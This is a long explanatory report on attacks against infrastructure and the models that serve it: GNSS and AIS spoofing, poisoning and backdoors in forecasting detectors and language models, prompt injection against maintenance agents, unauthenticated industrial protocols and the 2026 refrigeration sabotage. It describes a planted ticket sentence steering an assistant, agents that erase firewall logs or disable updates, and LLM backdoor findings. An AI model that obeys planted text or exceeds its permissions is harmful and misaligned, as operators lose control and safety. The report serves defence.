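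This is strong evidence that the ship's receiver produced false positions, but weaker evidence that the crew steered by them. The attribution to spoofing came from outside analysts, and the ship's owner, MSC, had not publicly confirmed it when Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*.

Investigators have established that GPS interference occurred before a fatal plane crash in New Mexico in May 2026, but they have not yet determined what caused the crash. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) reports that the pilots had received a warning about the jamming, and that experts thought they could have landed using ground-based navigation or by sight.

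Lloyd's List notes reports that the tanker Ceres I was manipulating its own broadcast position around the time it collided with the tanker Hafnia Nile. But a false broadcast would not have hidden a tanker from a lookout, and the criminal case in Singapore concerns a lookout who allegedly saw the ships closing on each other and did not tell the officer in charge.

### False ship positions and the models that read them

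Ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). International rules require it on ships above 300 gross tons and on all passenger ships. AIS positions come from the ship's satellite receiver, so spoofing satellite signals across a region gives many ships false positions at once. A crew can also falsify its own broadcast even when the receiver is working correctly.

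Raymaker and colleagues distinguish ships that falsify their own positions from those affected by outside interference by checking whether neighbouring ships show the same displacement. The sanctioned tanker Hyperion appeared to travel in circles on land near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normal positions, which suggests that it falsified its own. Switching off AIS would have left a gap in the record and attracted attention from insurers and ports, whereas a continuous false track can mislead distant observers. The researchers counted between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships that probably falsified their positions, depending on how strict the test was.

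A ship 120 nautical miles from port and travelling at 15 knots will arrive in eight hours. If spoofing makes it appear 60 nautical miles closer, an arrival-time model will predict four hours, and the terminal will call in crane crews and lorries four hours early. A routing model that estimates congestion from AIS could send other ships around a queue that doesn't exist, or into a real one that appears to be elsewhere.

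A sanctions-screening model may miss a tanker that conceals a visit to an oil terminal, or flag an innocent ship because spoofing makes it appear to pass a forbidden port. A matching identity number doesn't prove which ship is involved, because some ships broadcast numbers that belong to sanctioned vessels. Before raising an alert, the model should check whether the reported positions of nearby ships jumped at the same time, which would suggest regional spoofing rather than deception by the ship's own crew.

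To find false positions, Raymaker and colleagues flag a ship that appears on land, exceeds 60 knots or is more than 5 km from where its previous speed and course should have taken it. For example, a ship heading north at 20 knots should be 3.7 km further north after six minutes. If its next report puts it 8 km east of the last one, the implied speed of 43 knots is within the limit, but the ship is still flagged because it is nearly 9 km from its predicted position.

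Large jumps in a ship's reported position are easy to reject. *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) cites an estimate by the tracking company Windward that these jumps averaged 6,300 km in early 2025, up from 600 km a quarter earlier. Spoofing that shifts the position gradually is harder to detect, because each new report lies close to the path predicted from the last. The speed and course in an AIS message usually come from the same satellite receiver as the position, so they can be false and still match it.

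The ship's crew or an onboard model should calculate the expected position from the gyrocompass and the speed log, which measures speed through the water. If that position and the satellite position move apart by one nautical mile every hour, either there is a one-knot current or something is wrong with the receiver. A radar bearing and distance to a known headland can show which. A lorry's wheel speed and gyroscope allow a similar comparison, with no current to account for.

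### What each defence catches and costs

| Defence | What it catches | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed satellite data | Forged navigation messages | Jamming, and genuine signals replayed late | Free to use, often only a software update |
| Several antennas | False signals that all arrive from one direction | False signals from several directions | Extra antennas and a receiver that compares them |
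| Inertial sensors | Sudden jumps in position | Slow drags, since the sensors' own errors grow | Rises steeply with accuracy |
| Radar | Positions that contradict the coast or fixed marks | Errors in open sea | Low on ships that already carry it |
| Network time over fibre | False satellite time | Tampered network delays, or a false source clock | Fibre and timing equipment at each site |
| Holdover clock | Sudden time changes, and it keeps time during jamming | Drags slower than its own drift | Low for simple quartz, much higher for rubidium |
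| Ground-based radio navigation | False satellite time or position | Areas without transmitters | Transmitters across a region, plus receivers |

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) adds a tag to the satellites' navigation messages so that a receiver can check that they came from Galileo unaltered. The European Commission declared it operational on 24 July 2025, and ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) puts its coverage at close to 100% of the world. Since December 2025, newly registered lorries and buses in the EU must carry a tachograph (a device that records driving time) with OSNMA built in, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Some timing receivers for critical infrastructure also support OSNMA, and there are plans for Galileo to authenticate GPS navigation data as well.

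Signing the message does not authenticate its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its own time and position. A genuine message that arrives a microsecond late still carries a valid tag, but makes its satellite seem 300 metres further away. Galileo also releases the key for each tag slightly later than the tag itself, so the receiver needs to know roughly what time it is to reject a forgery made after the release. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) reports attacks that deceived two commercial receivers and two software-based ones by manipulating their estimate of the time. A separate, trustworthy clock makes this attack harder.

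Another service will encrypt one of Galileo's ranging signals, which receivers use to measure their distance from the satellites. Internal testing began in December 2025, and the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* gives 2026 as the target for covering all the satellites.

For the grid, *Quantum Protocols for Time Synchronisation and Distribution* (2026) recommends more conventional backups, because phasor units need time only to the microsecond, which ordinary equipment can deliver, and fitting quantum clocks at more than 1,800 sites would be impractical. Its realistic options include eLoran, a ground-based radio system, and time signals sent over fibre. RNTF, a group that campaigns for GPS backups, reports in *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) that the British government is also urging the International Maritime Organization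 to approve eLoran for ships' navigation systems.

The usual protocol for sending time over fibre measures a message's round trip and assumes that both directions take equally long. If an intruder delays messages in one direction by 53 microseconds, the clock will be wrong by half that, which is enough to exceed the phasor limit. Baweja cites a proof that the protocol's standard version can't be secured against an attacker who replays messages. A fibre link also gives no protection if its source clock follows the same spoofed satellites.

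*Quantum Protocols* cites a 2019 study that estimated a 30-day GPS outage would cost the US power sector $212–338 million. If such an outage had a 1% chance each year, the expected annual loss would be only about $1,200–1,900 for each of 1,800 phasor sites. That would hardly justify an expensive clock at every site, but the estimate does not cover an attacker who spoofs a single substation to trip a generator. The invented grid operator should therefore spend first at sites where a phase angle triggers an automatic action. It could install an oven-heated oscillator at each of these sites, check it over fibre every hour, and block the action whenever the clocks disagree by more than the oscillator's normal drift. At sites that only record angles for later study, checking the satellites against one another and forwarding the receiver's alarms may be enough.

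## Protecting what AI models learn from and read

A spoofed clock or meter misleads a running model only while the false signal lasts, but the damage can outlast the attack by years if the data historian stores the false readings and an engineer later trains a model on them. Language models are also vulnerable because they act on text as well as measurements, and anyone who can write a maintenance ticket can supply some of that text.

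### From the historian to the running model

Suppose the invented grid operator's software supplier updates the solar forecasting model every month. The supplier takes a model it has already trained on other customers' data, trains it further on the operator's records and sends back the result.

| Step | What happens | How someone could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Meters at the solar farms report output | Falsify the readings at a meter or on its link |
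| Storage | The historian keeps the readings | Edit old records |
| Labelling | Engineers mark days when panels were faulty, so that the model ignores them | Mark good days as faulty, or the reverse |
| Outside data | The supplier adds weather archives and other customers' records | Alter an archive before the supplier copies it |
| Starting model | The supplier loads a model trained earlier | Plant hidden behaviour in that model |
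| Training | A server adjusts the model to fit the data | Change the training program, or send a false contribution if several sites train together |
| Update | The operator installs the new model file | Swap the file on the way |
| Operation | Forecasts affect dispatch, and new readings go to the historian | Start again from the first row |

Data can go bad in the last step even without an attacker. If the model wrongly predicts that a solar farm will overload a line, the operator may tell the farm to cut its output, and the historian will then record low output for a sunny day.

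The operator controls storage, labelling and installation, while the supplier controls most of the rest and may depend on another company's archive or model. CISA and its partners advise owners to keep control of where their training data is stored and who can change it. They also suggest asking vendors for a software bill of materials (a list of a product's components) and for the origin of any AI model in the product.

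### Poisoning that shows and poisoning that waits

Some poisoning makes a model worse overall. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of training across several sites, contrasts this with targeted poisoning, which causes errors on chosen inputs and leaves the rest of the model's performance intact. A backdoor is a targeted attack that takes effect only when the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger.

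Suppose a demand forecast is usually wrong by 2%. Poisoning that doubles the error to 4% will show up in the next accuracy report. A backdoor that makes the forecast 30% too low on one day a year raises the year's average error to only about 2.08%, which nobody is likely to notice.

The pump model trained on relabelled bearing records has no trigger, but its failure is just as narrow.

Sánchez Collado, who tested poisoning on smart-grid models, treats broad poisoning as an attack on availability and targeted poisoning as an attack on integrity. This distinction would probably hold in a plant, where staff may switch off a detector that keeps getting worse but will go on trusting one with a backdoor.

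An attacker using a backdoor usually has to get in twice, once to corrupt the training and again to put the trigger into live data. Authenticating live measurements can therefore block the trigger even after the operator has installed a poisoned model. Authentication won't help if the trigger is a natural event, such as a very cold Sunday, or if the attacker can create it from outside by switching a large load on and off.

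### Slow drift

Pumps wear and filters clog, so a detector trained on last year's data raises more and more false alarms. Engineers retrain it on recent data to correct this, but an attacker who can alter that data can change what the detector accepts as normal.

Suppose a detector monitors the pressure in a pipe. It has learned a mean of 10.0 bar and accepts readings within 0.3 bar of the mean. Each retraining moves the mean one fifth of the way to the recent data:

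new mean = old mean + (recent average − old mean) / 5

An intruder who controls the sensor always reports 0.25 bar above the current mean. This raises no alarm, and each retraining moves the mean up by 0.25 / 5 = 0.05 bar.

| Retrainings so far | Learned mean | Highest reading accepted | False reading | Fixed limit of 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.30 | 10.25 | Passes |
| 1 | 10.05 | 10.35 | 10.30 | Passes |
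| 5 | 10.25 | 10.55 | 10.50 | Passes |
| 6 | 10.30 | 10.60 | 10.55 | Alarm |
| 20 | 11.00 | 11.30 | 11.25 | Alarm |

After 20 retrainings the mean is 11.0 bar, and the detector has never raised an alarm. It now accepts a pressure it would have rejected at the start. It would also reject the true pressure of 10.0 bar, which is now far below the mean, so the intruder can't simply stop without setting off the alarm.

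The retraining schedule limits how fast the attack can proceed. Twenty retrainings take almost five months if done weekly, but less than three weeks if done nightly. Comparing each new mean with the previous one would not reveal the attack, because the difference is always 0.05, which looks harmless.

A limit that retraining doesn't change does help. If engineers set it at 10.5 bar at commissioning, the false readings exceed it after the sixth retraining. An intruder who knows the limit can stop at 10.5, so it only limits the error to half a bar. It will also raise false alarms if engineers fit a stronger pump and the normal pressure rises to 10.6. Someone then has to approve a new limit, and should first check the pressure with a separate gauge.

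The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says that slow changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. That is probably right most of the time, since pumps wear out far more often than intruders poison detectors. But an intruder who has read the same advice will make changes gradually, so a slow change still needs an explanation, such as a maintenance record of a worn part.

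### Poisoning a water plant's detector

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, poisoned neural-network detectors that retrain on plant data. They used an autoencoder and recordings from SWaT, a small research water-treatment plant. They describe the attack as the first of its kind; earlier work had concentrated on evading detectors after training.

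Their simulated attacker controlled one sensor and knew everything about the detector. The attacker wanted the detector to accept a particular false reading later, such as a low level reported for a full tank, which would make the controller overfill the tank. The detector was retrained only on data that raised no alarm, so the poisoned readings also had to look normal. Like the pressure example, the simpler of their two methods moves the readings towards the planned false one in steps too small to raise an alarm.

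The researchers tried seven falsifications. When the detector examined two successive readings at a time, the simpler method succeeded with all seven, and five required only one or two poisoned sequences. When the detector examined 30 readings at a time, six still succeeded, but they required between 5 and 39 poisoned sequences.

The detector's average F1 score fell only slightly, from about 0.85 to 0.83, when it examined longer stretches. Halving the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 also made poisoning harder and caused many attempts to fail. The researchers could lower the threshold to 0.05 without causing false alarms on this plant's data, but that may not be possible in a working plant with more varied conditions.

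Two detectors running side by side resisted poisoning best. In a test on artificial signals, an attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences to defeat a detector with a short window, 5 to defeat one with a long window, and 62 to defeat both together.

These tests probably overstate the danger in some respects. Few intruders would know a detector's exact parameters, and the researchers worked with recorded data, so no controller or operator could react to the false readings. Many of the attacks on artificial signals needed several times as much poisoned data as original training data. An intruder would have to keep injecting it for a long time, and ordinary changes in the plant could undo the work. On the other hand, Kravchik and colleagues gave their attacker control of only one sensor, and an intruder in an RTU might control dozens.

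### Forecasts that fail on cue

A poisoned forecast does the most harm when the grid has little room for error. A 10% error at three in the morning may do almost no harm, while the same error during the evening peak could overload a line. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that exploits this difference. It targets forecasts of distributed energy resources, such as rooftop solar panels. Local grid operators use these forecasts to plan how they run their equipment.

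The GridTroj attack looks for the part of the forecast period in which an error would disrupt operations most. It takes its false forecast from real past conditions and adjusts it slightly so that it looks plausible. The attacker can observe the forecasts and the decisions that follow from them, but doesn't know how the victim's model works internally. On three grid-operation tasks, GridTroj caused more disruption than the other attacks tested. In one comparison it did more damage than an earlier backdoor while distorting the forecast less.

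An operator that accepts or rejects model updates by their average forecast error could therefore miss the more harmful of two backdoors. It should also run the updated model's forecasts through the dispatch model and compare the resulting costs and any broken limits with those from the old model's forecasts. This check will still miss a backdoor unless the test data happens to contain the trigger.

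Chen and colleagues train the trigger and the forecasting model together. This seems to suit a dishonest model supplier better than an intruder who can only edit an archive, although they also consider attackers who supply poisoned data. They describe an earlier attack on forecasts that poisoned a random half of the training samples, which a defender would have a fair chance of noticing. GridTroj instead selects the samples it poisons, and spreads its trigger over several parts of the input when the model relies on several.

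### Training one model across several sites

A small utility may have too few records to train a good model. Federated learning lets several utilities train one together. Each utility trains a copy on its own records and sends the resulting changes to a coordinator, which averages them and returns the updated model. Customers' electricity-use data stays at the utility that collected it, but the coordinator can't check whether a utility's records are genuine.

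*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes two ways to exploit this. In data poisoning, someone corrupts the records at a site, which then follows the normal training process on bad data. In model poisoning, a participant directly sends a false model change, which doesn't have to match any data.

Suppose nine of ten utilities propose raising one of the model's parameters by 1.0, and an intruder at the tenth proposes 11. The average is 2.0, so one site has doubled the change. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a few extreme values can't move far, such as the median, which is still 1.0 here.

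The intruder can respond by staying within the normal range. If honest proposals run from 0.8 to 1.2, a site that always proposes 1.2 looks honest but still pushes the model up a little each round, like the slow drift in the pressure example. Using the median can also make forecasts less accurate for honest sites. If one utility serves a ski resort and its demand peaks in winter, unlike demand at the other nine, the shared model may forecast that peak badly.

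The evidence on how well averaging protects a shared model is mixed. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* cites experiments in which averaging diluted mislabelled data enough that the poisoning largely failed. But *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that targeted model poisoning works even against aggregation designed to tolerate malicious participants, and that in one form of federated training, backdoors survive further training on clean data. These findings are compatible because an honest site with bad records contributes only its normal share, while an intruder who writes the update can make it as large as the rules permit. Both works are general surveys, so a group of utilities can't use them to work out how many compromised members its load forecast could withstand. The group would have to simulate that with its own data.

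NSA and its partners list federated learning as a privacy technique and recommend combining it with secure multi-party computation, which calculates a joint result without revealing each party's contribution. But using this method to average the sites' updates can also prevent the coordinator from spotting a suspicious one. A group that fears poisoning more than disclosure may prefer to let the coordinator see each site's update.

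### Language models and 250 documents

A large language model learns from far more text than anyone can check. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of documents an attacker must corrupt hardly grows as the training text grows, so the size of the training set offers little protection.

Researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

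The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones an attacker needed. This matters to an operator that fine-tunes a language model on its own maintenance tickets, because one contractor may write several hundred a year.

It also casts doubt on a defence that NSA and its partners suggest, adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. The agencies say this works only if there are few poisoned examples, but for language models even a few hundred may be too many.

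Producing gibberish is a simple, obvious behaviour, however. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex behaviour, such as misusing a tool in a certain situation, would take more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted this way survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

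Getting documents into the training text can be cheap for an attacker. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. According to NSA and its partners, about $1,000 would often buy a large enough share of a dataset to poison it effectively, and in one case $60 would be enough. Most predictive models in plants never learn from web text, so this risk applies mainly to the language models that operators buy or download.

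### Defending the data and the model

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A digital signature is a tag made with a private key, and anyone can check the tag with the matching public key. NSA and its partners advise owners to sign the original dataset and to have each person who changes it sign the new version. They also advise stopping a training run and auditing the whole database if the database fails its certificate check at the start of the run.

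Signing the model file in the same way lets an operator reject a file that someone swapped on its way from the supplier. But a signed file can still be wrong, because the signature only shows who approved it. An employee with a valid key can relabel data from worn bearings as healthy and sign the change.

The agencies also recommend a provenance record, which is a signed log of where each piece of data came from and what happened to it. People can add entries but can't change old ones. The record is most useful after an attack. If the operator learns that one solar farm's meter has been giving false readings since March, the record shows which training runs used those readings, and the supplier can repeat the runs without them. This works only if the supplier also keeps a record and still has the rest of the data.

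A second engineer can check labels by labelling a random sample without seeing the first engineer's answers. If 2% of 10,000 records carry a false label, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If an attacker changed only 20 records, the chance falls to 26%. Samples should therefore concentrate on records of the failures that would do the most damage. Some poisoning alters the data but leaves the labels correct, which *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* describes as generally harder to detect.

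A frozen reference set is past data with known correct answers that the operator keeps offline and never uses for training. Every new model has to do well on it. In the pressure example, a recording from the first week would expose the drift, because the retrained detector would raise alarms on readings that engineers know to be good. The set becomes outdated as the plant changes, so engineers need to add new recordings while keeping the old ones.

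Testing a model on a reference set can't rule out a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a pattern of eight readings, each with 100 possible values. There are 10¹⁶ such patterns, and testing them all at a million a second would take more than 300 years. A real backdoor may respond to near matches, which would make it easier to find, but an operator can't count on that.

Staged release limits the damage from whatever the tests miss. The new model first runs beside the old one without controlling anything, then takes over at one site, and later at the rest. The operator keeps the old version in case it has to switch back. But a backdoor may not activate during the trial, and slow poisoning affects the old versions too. After 20 retrainings in the pressure example, going back one version only lowers the mean from 11.0 to 10.95, so the operator should also keep much older versions, including the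 one from commissioning.

Protection depends heavily on the supplier. NSA and its partners want developers of purchased models to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material, though undiscovered poisoned data could still be present. CISA and its partners add that a vendor should tell customers if it finds signs that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. An operator can write both duties into the contract, along with a right to refuse updates.

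### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

In prompt injection, a language model follows instructions planted in a document. This is possible because the model receives the user's instructions and the document as one stream of text. Developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions, but the model itself has to distinguish them from the document's text, and it can make mistakes.

Suppose an AI assistant reads each day's maintenance tickets and lists the pumps that need attention. A contractor who skipped the inspection of pump 7 ends a ticket with a sentence telling any AI that reads it to treat the pump as inspected. A supervisor would find that sentence suspicious, but the assistant may follow it and leave pump 7 off the list. Unlike poisoning, this attack requires no access to the model's training and takes effect immediately.

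An attacker may not need an account to plant text that an AI model will read. Many systems record the user name from a failed login, so a stranger can put text into a log by entering it as a user name. Some devices broadcast their own names on the network, and an assistant that compiles an inventory will read whatever name it finds. A manual can contain white text on a white page, which a person won't see but a program will extract with the rest.

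Operators can filter incoming text for likely instructions, but attackers can reword them endlessly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends such filters but says input controls only partly reduce the risk. Operators should assume that some planted instructions will get through, and limit what the model can do if they do.

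### What tool access adds

If someone planted a sentence in one of the procedures California ISO's outage assistant searches, the assistant could mislead the person reading its answer. An AI agent can also act on what it reads through tools, which are programs it may call to search files, send messages or change settings. A planted sentence could make an agent email a network diagram to a stranger, cancel an inspection or, if it can write to a controller, change a set point.

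The agencies call one form of this a confused deputy, a trusted agent that someone with fewer rights manipulates into acting for them. In the invented plant, the contractor can't change a set point but can write tickets. If an agent that reads those tickets can change set points, the contractor can use it to change them. The log will show a command from an authorized agent, so the cause may take a long time to find.

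In a fictional case in the guidance, a company gives an agent broad permissions so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, which destroys the evidence in the logs.

Agents can also do harm without an attacker. The agencies describe an agent whose goal is to keep a system running as much as possible, and which disables security updates because they require a restart. This example is especially relevant to plant owners, who often give their systems that goal.

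### How far official guidance lets agents go

In their December 2025 principles, CISA and its partners advise against using language models for safety decisions, mainly because these models sometimes invent plausible but false information. They also note that developers usually build some randomness into a model's output, so the same input can produce different answers. That makes it hard to use the usual safety tests, in which engineers give a device a known input and expect the same response every time.

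The 2026 guidance on agents is stricter about where to use them, recommending them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. The guidance is written mainly for office IT and refers readers to the December 2025 principles for governance in OT. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the warning that autonomy, tool access and high privileges together create openings for prompt injection and for failures that spread between connected systems.

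Under this advice, an agent could reasonably summarize alarms or draft a work order for someone to check. Letting it control the invented operator's battery would be hard to reconcile with the advice. The operator's existing dispatch model is numerical and takes no text input, so prompt injection doesn't affect it, but a supplier could add a language model in a later update.

### Limiting what an agent can do

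One-way export is the strongest of these limits. The plant sends copies of its data to the agent over a link with no path back. A planted instruction could then corrupt a report but couldn't reach a valve directly. CISA and its partners recommend this pattern, or at least one in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no standing access to the OT network. The protection ends wherever results return to the plant, for instance when an engineer copies a recommended setting into a controller or installs a new model from a memory stick. One-way export also doesn't stop poisoned records from reaching the agent.

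An agent that needs to send requests should have its own identity and cryptographic keys. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise keeping a register of approved agents, refusing any agent or key that isn't on it, and checking permissions at each request instead of once at start-up. CISA and its partners add that logs should distinguish an AI system from human users and ordinary machines. Separate identities let operators limit each agent's rights and trace its actions. They don't stop prompt injection, because a misled agent still sends its requests under its own valid identity.

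An operator can also split the work between agents. One reads the untrusted tickets and may only fill in a form with a pump number and a fault code. Another can create work orders but sees only the form. The form has no field for a planted sentence about firewall logs, but a false entry that fits the form, such as "pump 7, inspected", would still get through.

The agencies want a person to approve each action that could have serious consequences. Approval becomes less reliable as the number of requests increases. Someone who spends 20 seconds on each of 300 requests a day needs 100 minutes for them, and will probably start approving by habit. Approval also fails if the agent writes the summary that the person reads, because a planted instruction can shape the summary too. An agent might describe a command that sets the maximum discharge to zero as a routine battery adjustment. The approval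 screen should therefore take the command directly from the control software and show it beside the current value and the ticket that prompted it.

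## Authenticating commands and messages between machines

An AI agent with its own cryptographic key can prove which agent it is, but many of the controllers it might command have no way to check. They act on any message in the right format, whether it comes from an operator, a dispatch model or an intruder. The cryptography needed to fix this has existed for decades, but it is hard to add to old equipment that must react within milliseconds.

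### Why a well-formed message is enough

Modbus, which the controller maker Modicon published in 1979, is still one of the most common industrial protocols. A Modbus command contains a device address, a function code (such as "write this value") and the data, plus a checksum if it travels over a serial cable. The receiving controller recalculates the checksum and discards the message if the result doesn't match the one sent.

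In a simplified version, the checksum is the last digit of the sum of all the other digits. A command to device 4, with function 6 and value 61, has the sum 4 + 6 + 6 + 1 = 17, so its checksum is 7. If electrical noise turns the 61 into 31, the sum becomes 14, which doesn't match the checksum of 7, and the controller rejects the message. But an intruder who wants to send 31 can write 4 as the checksum. The real formula is more complicated, but it is also public and requires no secret key.

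DNP3, which many North American electricity and water utilities use to communicate with distant equipment, dates from the 1990s. Its messages include the sender's number, which the receiver doesn't verify in the original version. GOOSE (generic object-oriented substation event) carries urgent signals inside a substation, such as an order to open a breaker. One relay broadcasts the message over the local network, and every relay set up to receive it reacts. Basic GOOSE numbers its messages so that receivers can ignore repeats, but anyone on the network can see the current number and use the next one in a forged message.

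The designers of all three expected the network to be closed, with one company's cables in that company's own buildings, and therefore hard to get onto. That assumption fails once a supplier has remote access or someone plugs in a mobile modem to avoid driving to the site.

### Four protections that people confuse

A supplier who calls a link "encrypted" may be promising only one of four things an operator needs.

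Encrypting a message keeps outsiders from reading it but does not necessarily stop them from changing it. Suppose the control centre sends the water tower a set point of 6 metres, which is 0110 in binary, and encrypts it by flipping each bit where the secret key, 1011, has a 1. The encrypted message is 1101. An intruder who knows neither the key nor the set point flips the first bit, changing the message to 0101. The controller decrypts this to 1110, which is 14 metres. Modern encryption methods usually include a check that catches such changes, but older products may not.

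Authentication proves who sent a message. It normally proves integrity as well, because the tag on a message no longer matches if anyone alters the message.

Proof of freshness shows that a message is new. A replayed order to open the inlet valve still carries a valid authentication tag, but the receiver can detect the repeat if each message includes a number that only goes up, the time of sending, or a random value that the receiver has just supplied. Timestamps depend on the receiver's clock, so a spoofed satellite time signal could make an old command look new.

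Permission is a separate decision about what an authenticated sender may do. A maintenance contractor may need to read the tower's water level but not change its set point. Even the control centre has no reason to request a level of 14 metres in a tower that overflows at 8.

### Refrigerators that turned into heaters

Between 11 and 13 October 2026, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss in hundreds of French shops. They forced the equipment into defrost mode, which normally warms it briefly to melt ice. *Hackers overheated freezers at 700 French supermarkets* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that some units reached 50°C. The French authorities counted at least 15 fires, according to *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026).

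A second wave of attacks on the night of 1 to 2 November reached shops in many other countries and cold rooms at three sites of the French national blood service. James (2026) reports in *Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit* that the attackers reset units from their normal temperature of about −30°C to 110°C.

Published counts of the damage differ, mainly because they cover different dates and kinds of business. On the first day, the French chains reported that the attack had hit at least 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and 100 Coopérative U stores, according to B.T.'s *Danfoss-systemer ramt i cyberangreb på franske supermarkeder* (2026). The finance minister later put the total at about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, and the government's November report gives a similar figure. This is the best figure for October, although the attack also hit butchers,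 a slaughterhouse and food-processing plants.

The November counts are harder to reconcile. Canelakes counts at least 115 supermarkets in seven countries. gHale (2026), in *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning*, also lists seven countries, but with Finland in place of Romania. James counts at least six countries, and Euronews (2026), in *Which countries in Europe have been hit by fridge cyber incidents?*, counts nine. Martin (2026), in *French blood service hit by Europe-wide cyberattacks on refrigeration*, counts at least 11, but that figure covers businesses of every kind and includes France itself.

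Together these reports name 14 countries, including Greece, where James mentions one butcher's shop. The figure of 115 is a minimum because it leaves out small shops and whole countries. For example, The Citizen's *Italy holds security talks after European freezer cyberattacks* (2026) reports four outlets in Germany, which isn't among Canelakes' seven countries. Many of the 17 or more Dutch businesses in movetheneedle.news' *Supermarket fridge cyberattacks expose refrigeration security risks* (2026) were butchers and neighbourhood shops.

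### How the attackers got in

The attackers got in through control interfaces their owners had left open to the internet, some still with default passwords. The security company Sekoia found more than 2,700 Danfoss systems reachable from the internet on 11 October, about 1,700 of them in France, according to IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026). Most ran outdated software with known flaws. Danfoss confirmed default passwords only for the Dutch systems, which it said were also on insecure networks, so default passwords may not explain every break-in.

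Some of the equipment had a flaw that let an intruder skip the login. Danfoss published a warning about one such flaw in March 2025, and a fix was available by August. Other affected models were too old to receive updates, including one the company had phased out in 2016. In November 2026 Danfoss disclosed another critical flaw, but no authority has linked it to the attacks.

Canelakes reports that the attackers reached the blood service's cold rooms through a supplier's remote-monitoring software. A controller that accepts the supplier's connection will also accept commands sent over it, unless somebody has limited what the supplier may do. A rule that no blood freezer may be set above −20°C would have stopped the change to 110°C, whoever sent it. According to gHale, US agencies now recommend reviewing the permitted range of settings, among other steps.

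Such a limit catches only absurd values. At a Dutch frozen-food store, someone changed a setting from −20°C to −10°C, which might be normal for a different product.

According to IntelFusions, the attackers in France also changed the alarm thresholds so maintenance staff would not notice for hours. The blood service's monitoring did raise the alarm, and staff moved the stock or regained control without losing any blood products. A shop could get similar protection from a separate thermometer that sends its own alerts and does not accept commands from the refrigeration controller.

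On 9 November France blamed the October attack on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Paris prosecutor's office also concluded that the attackers acted for Iran, according to CBS News' *Iran behind France grocery store refrigerator and freezer hacks, prosecutor says*. Five days earlier, investigators had not established whether the same people carried out the November wave.

None of these accounts mentions AI, either in the refrigerators or among the attackers' tools. *Harden cooling systems now, feds warn critical infrastructure operators amid attacks* (Matishak, 2026) does list ordinary automation in the systems, including remote temperature monitoring, defrost control and energy optimization. If the hypothetical refrigerated depot's arrival model sent temperatures to a controller in such a system, an intruder could bypass the model and command the controller directly.

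### A train brake without a password

Owners or manufacturers had left the refrigeration controllers with weak logins, but the radio link between the two ends of an American freight train has no login. A device on the last wagon reports brake pressure to the locomotive, and in an emergency the driver can send the device a command to apply the brakes from the rear.

In July 2025 CISA disclosed that this link relies on a checksum to decide whether a command is valid, so anyone with suitable radio equipment who knows the format could send a brake command. CISA warned that this could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail, but it knew of no attack that had used the weakness.

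Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credited, says he first reported the problem in 2012. CISA said that the rail industry had known about it for more than a decade, and that an attacker would need access to the tracks, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol. These requirements make it hard to stop trains across a whole country, but they may not deter someone who wants to stop a single train. In August 2023 somebody stopped about 20 trains in Poland by broadcasting the tones of an older, equally unprotected emergency radio signal.

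The device on the last wagon uses no AI. It brakes automatically because waiting for a person would defeat its purpose. A software update can't fix the weakness because the protocol has no way to verify who sent a message. The industry plans to replace the protocol and tens of thousands of devices, which will take years.

### Radio signals that switch solar farms

Grid companies in central Europe use long-wave radio to switch street lamps, electric heating and renewable plants. The company EFR runs the transmitters, and small receivers at each site pick up messages addressed to them. At a hacker conference in December 2024, the security researchers Fabian Bräunlein and Luca Melette showed that the messages are neither encrypted nor authenticated, and that receivers they had bought accepted messages they had created.

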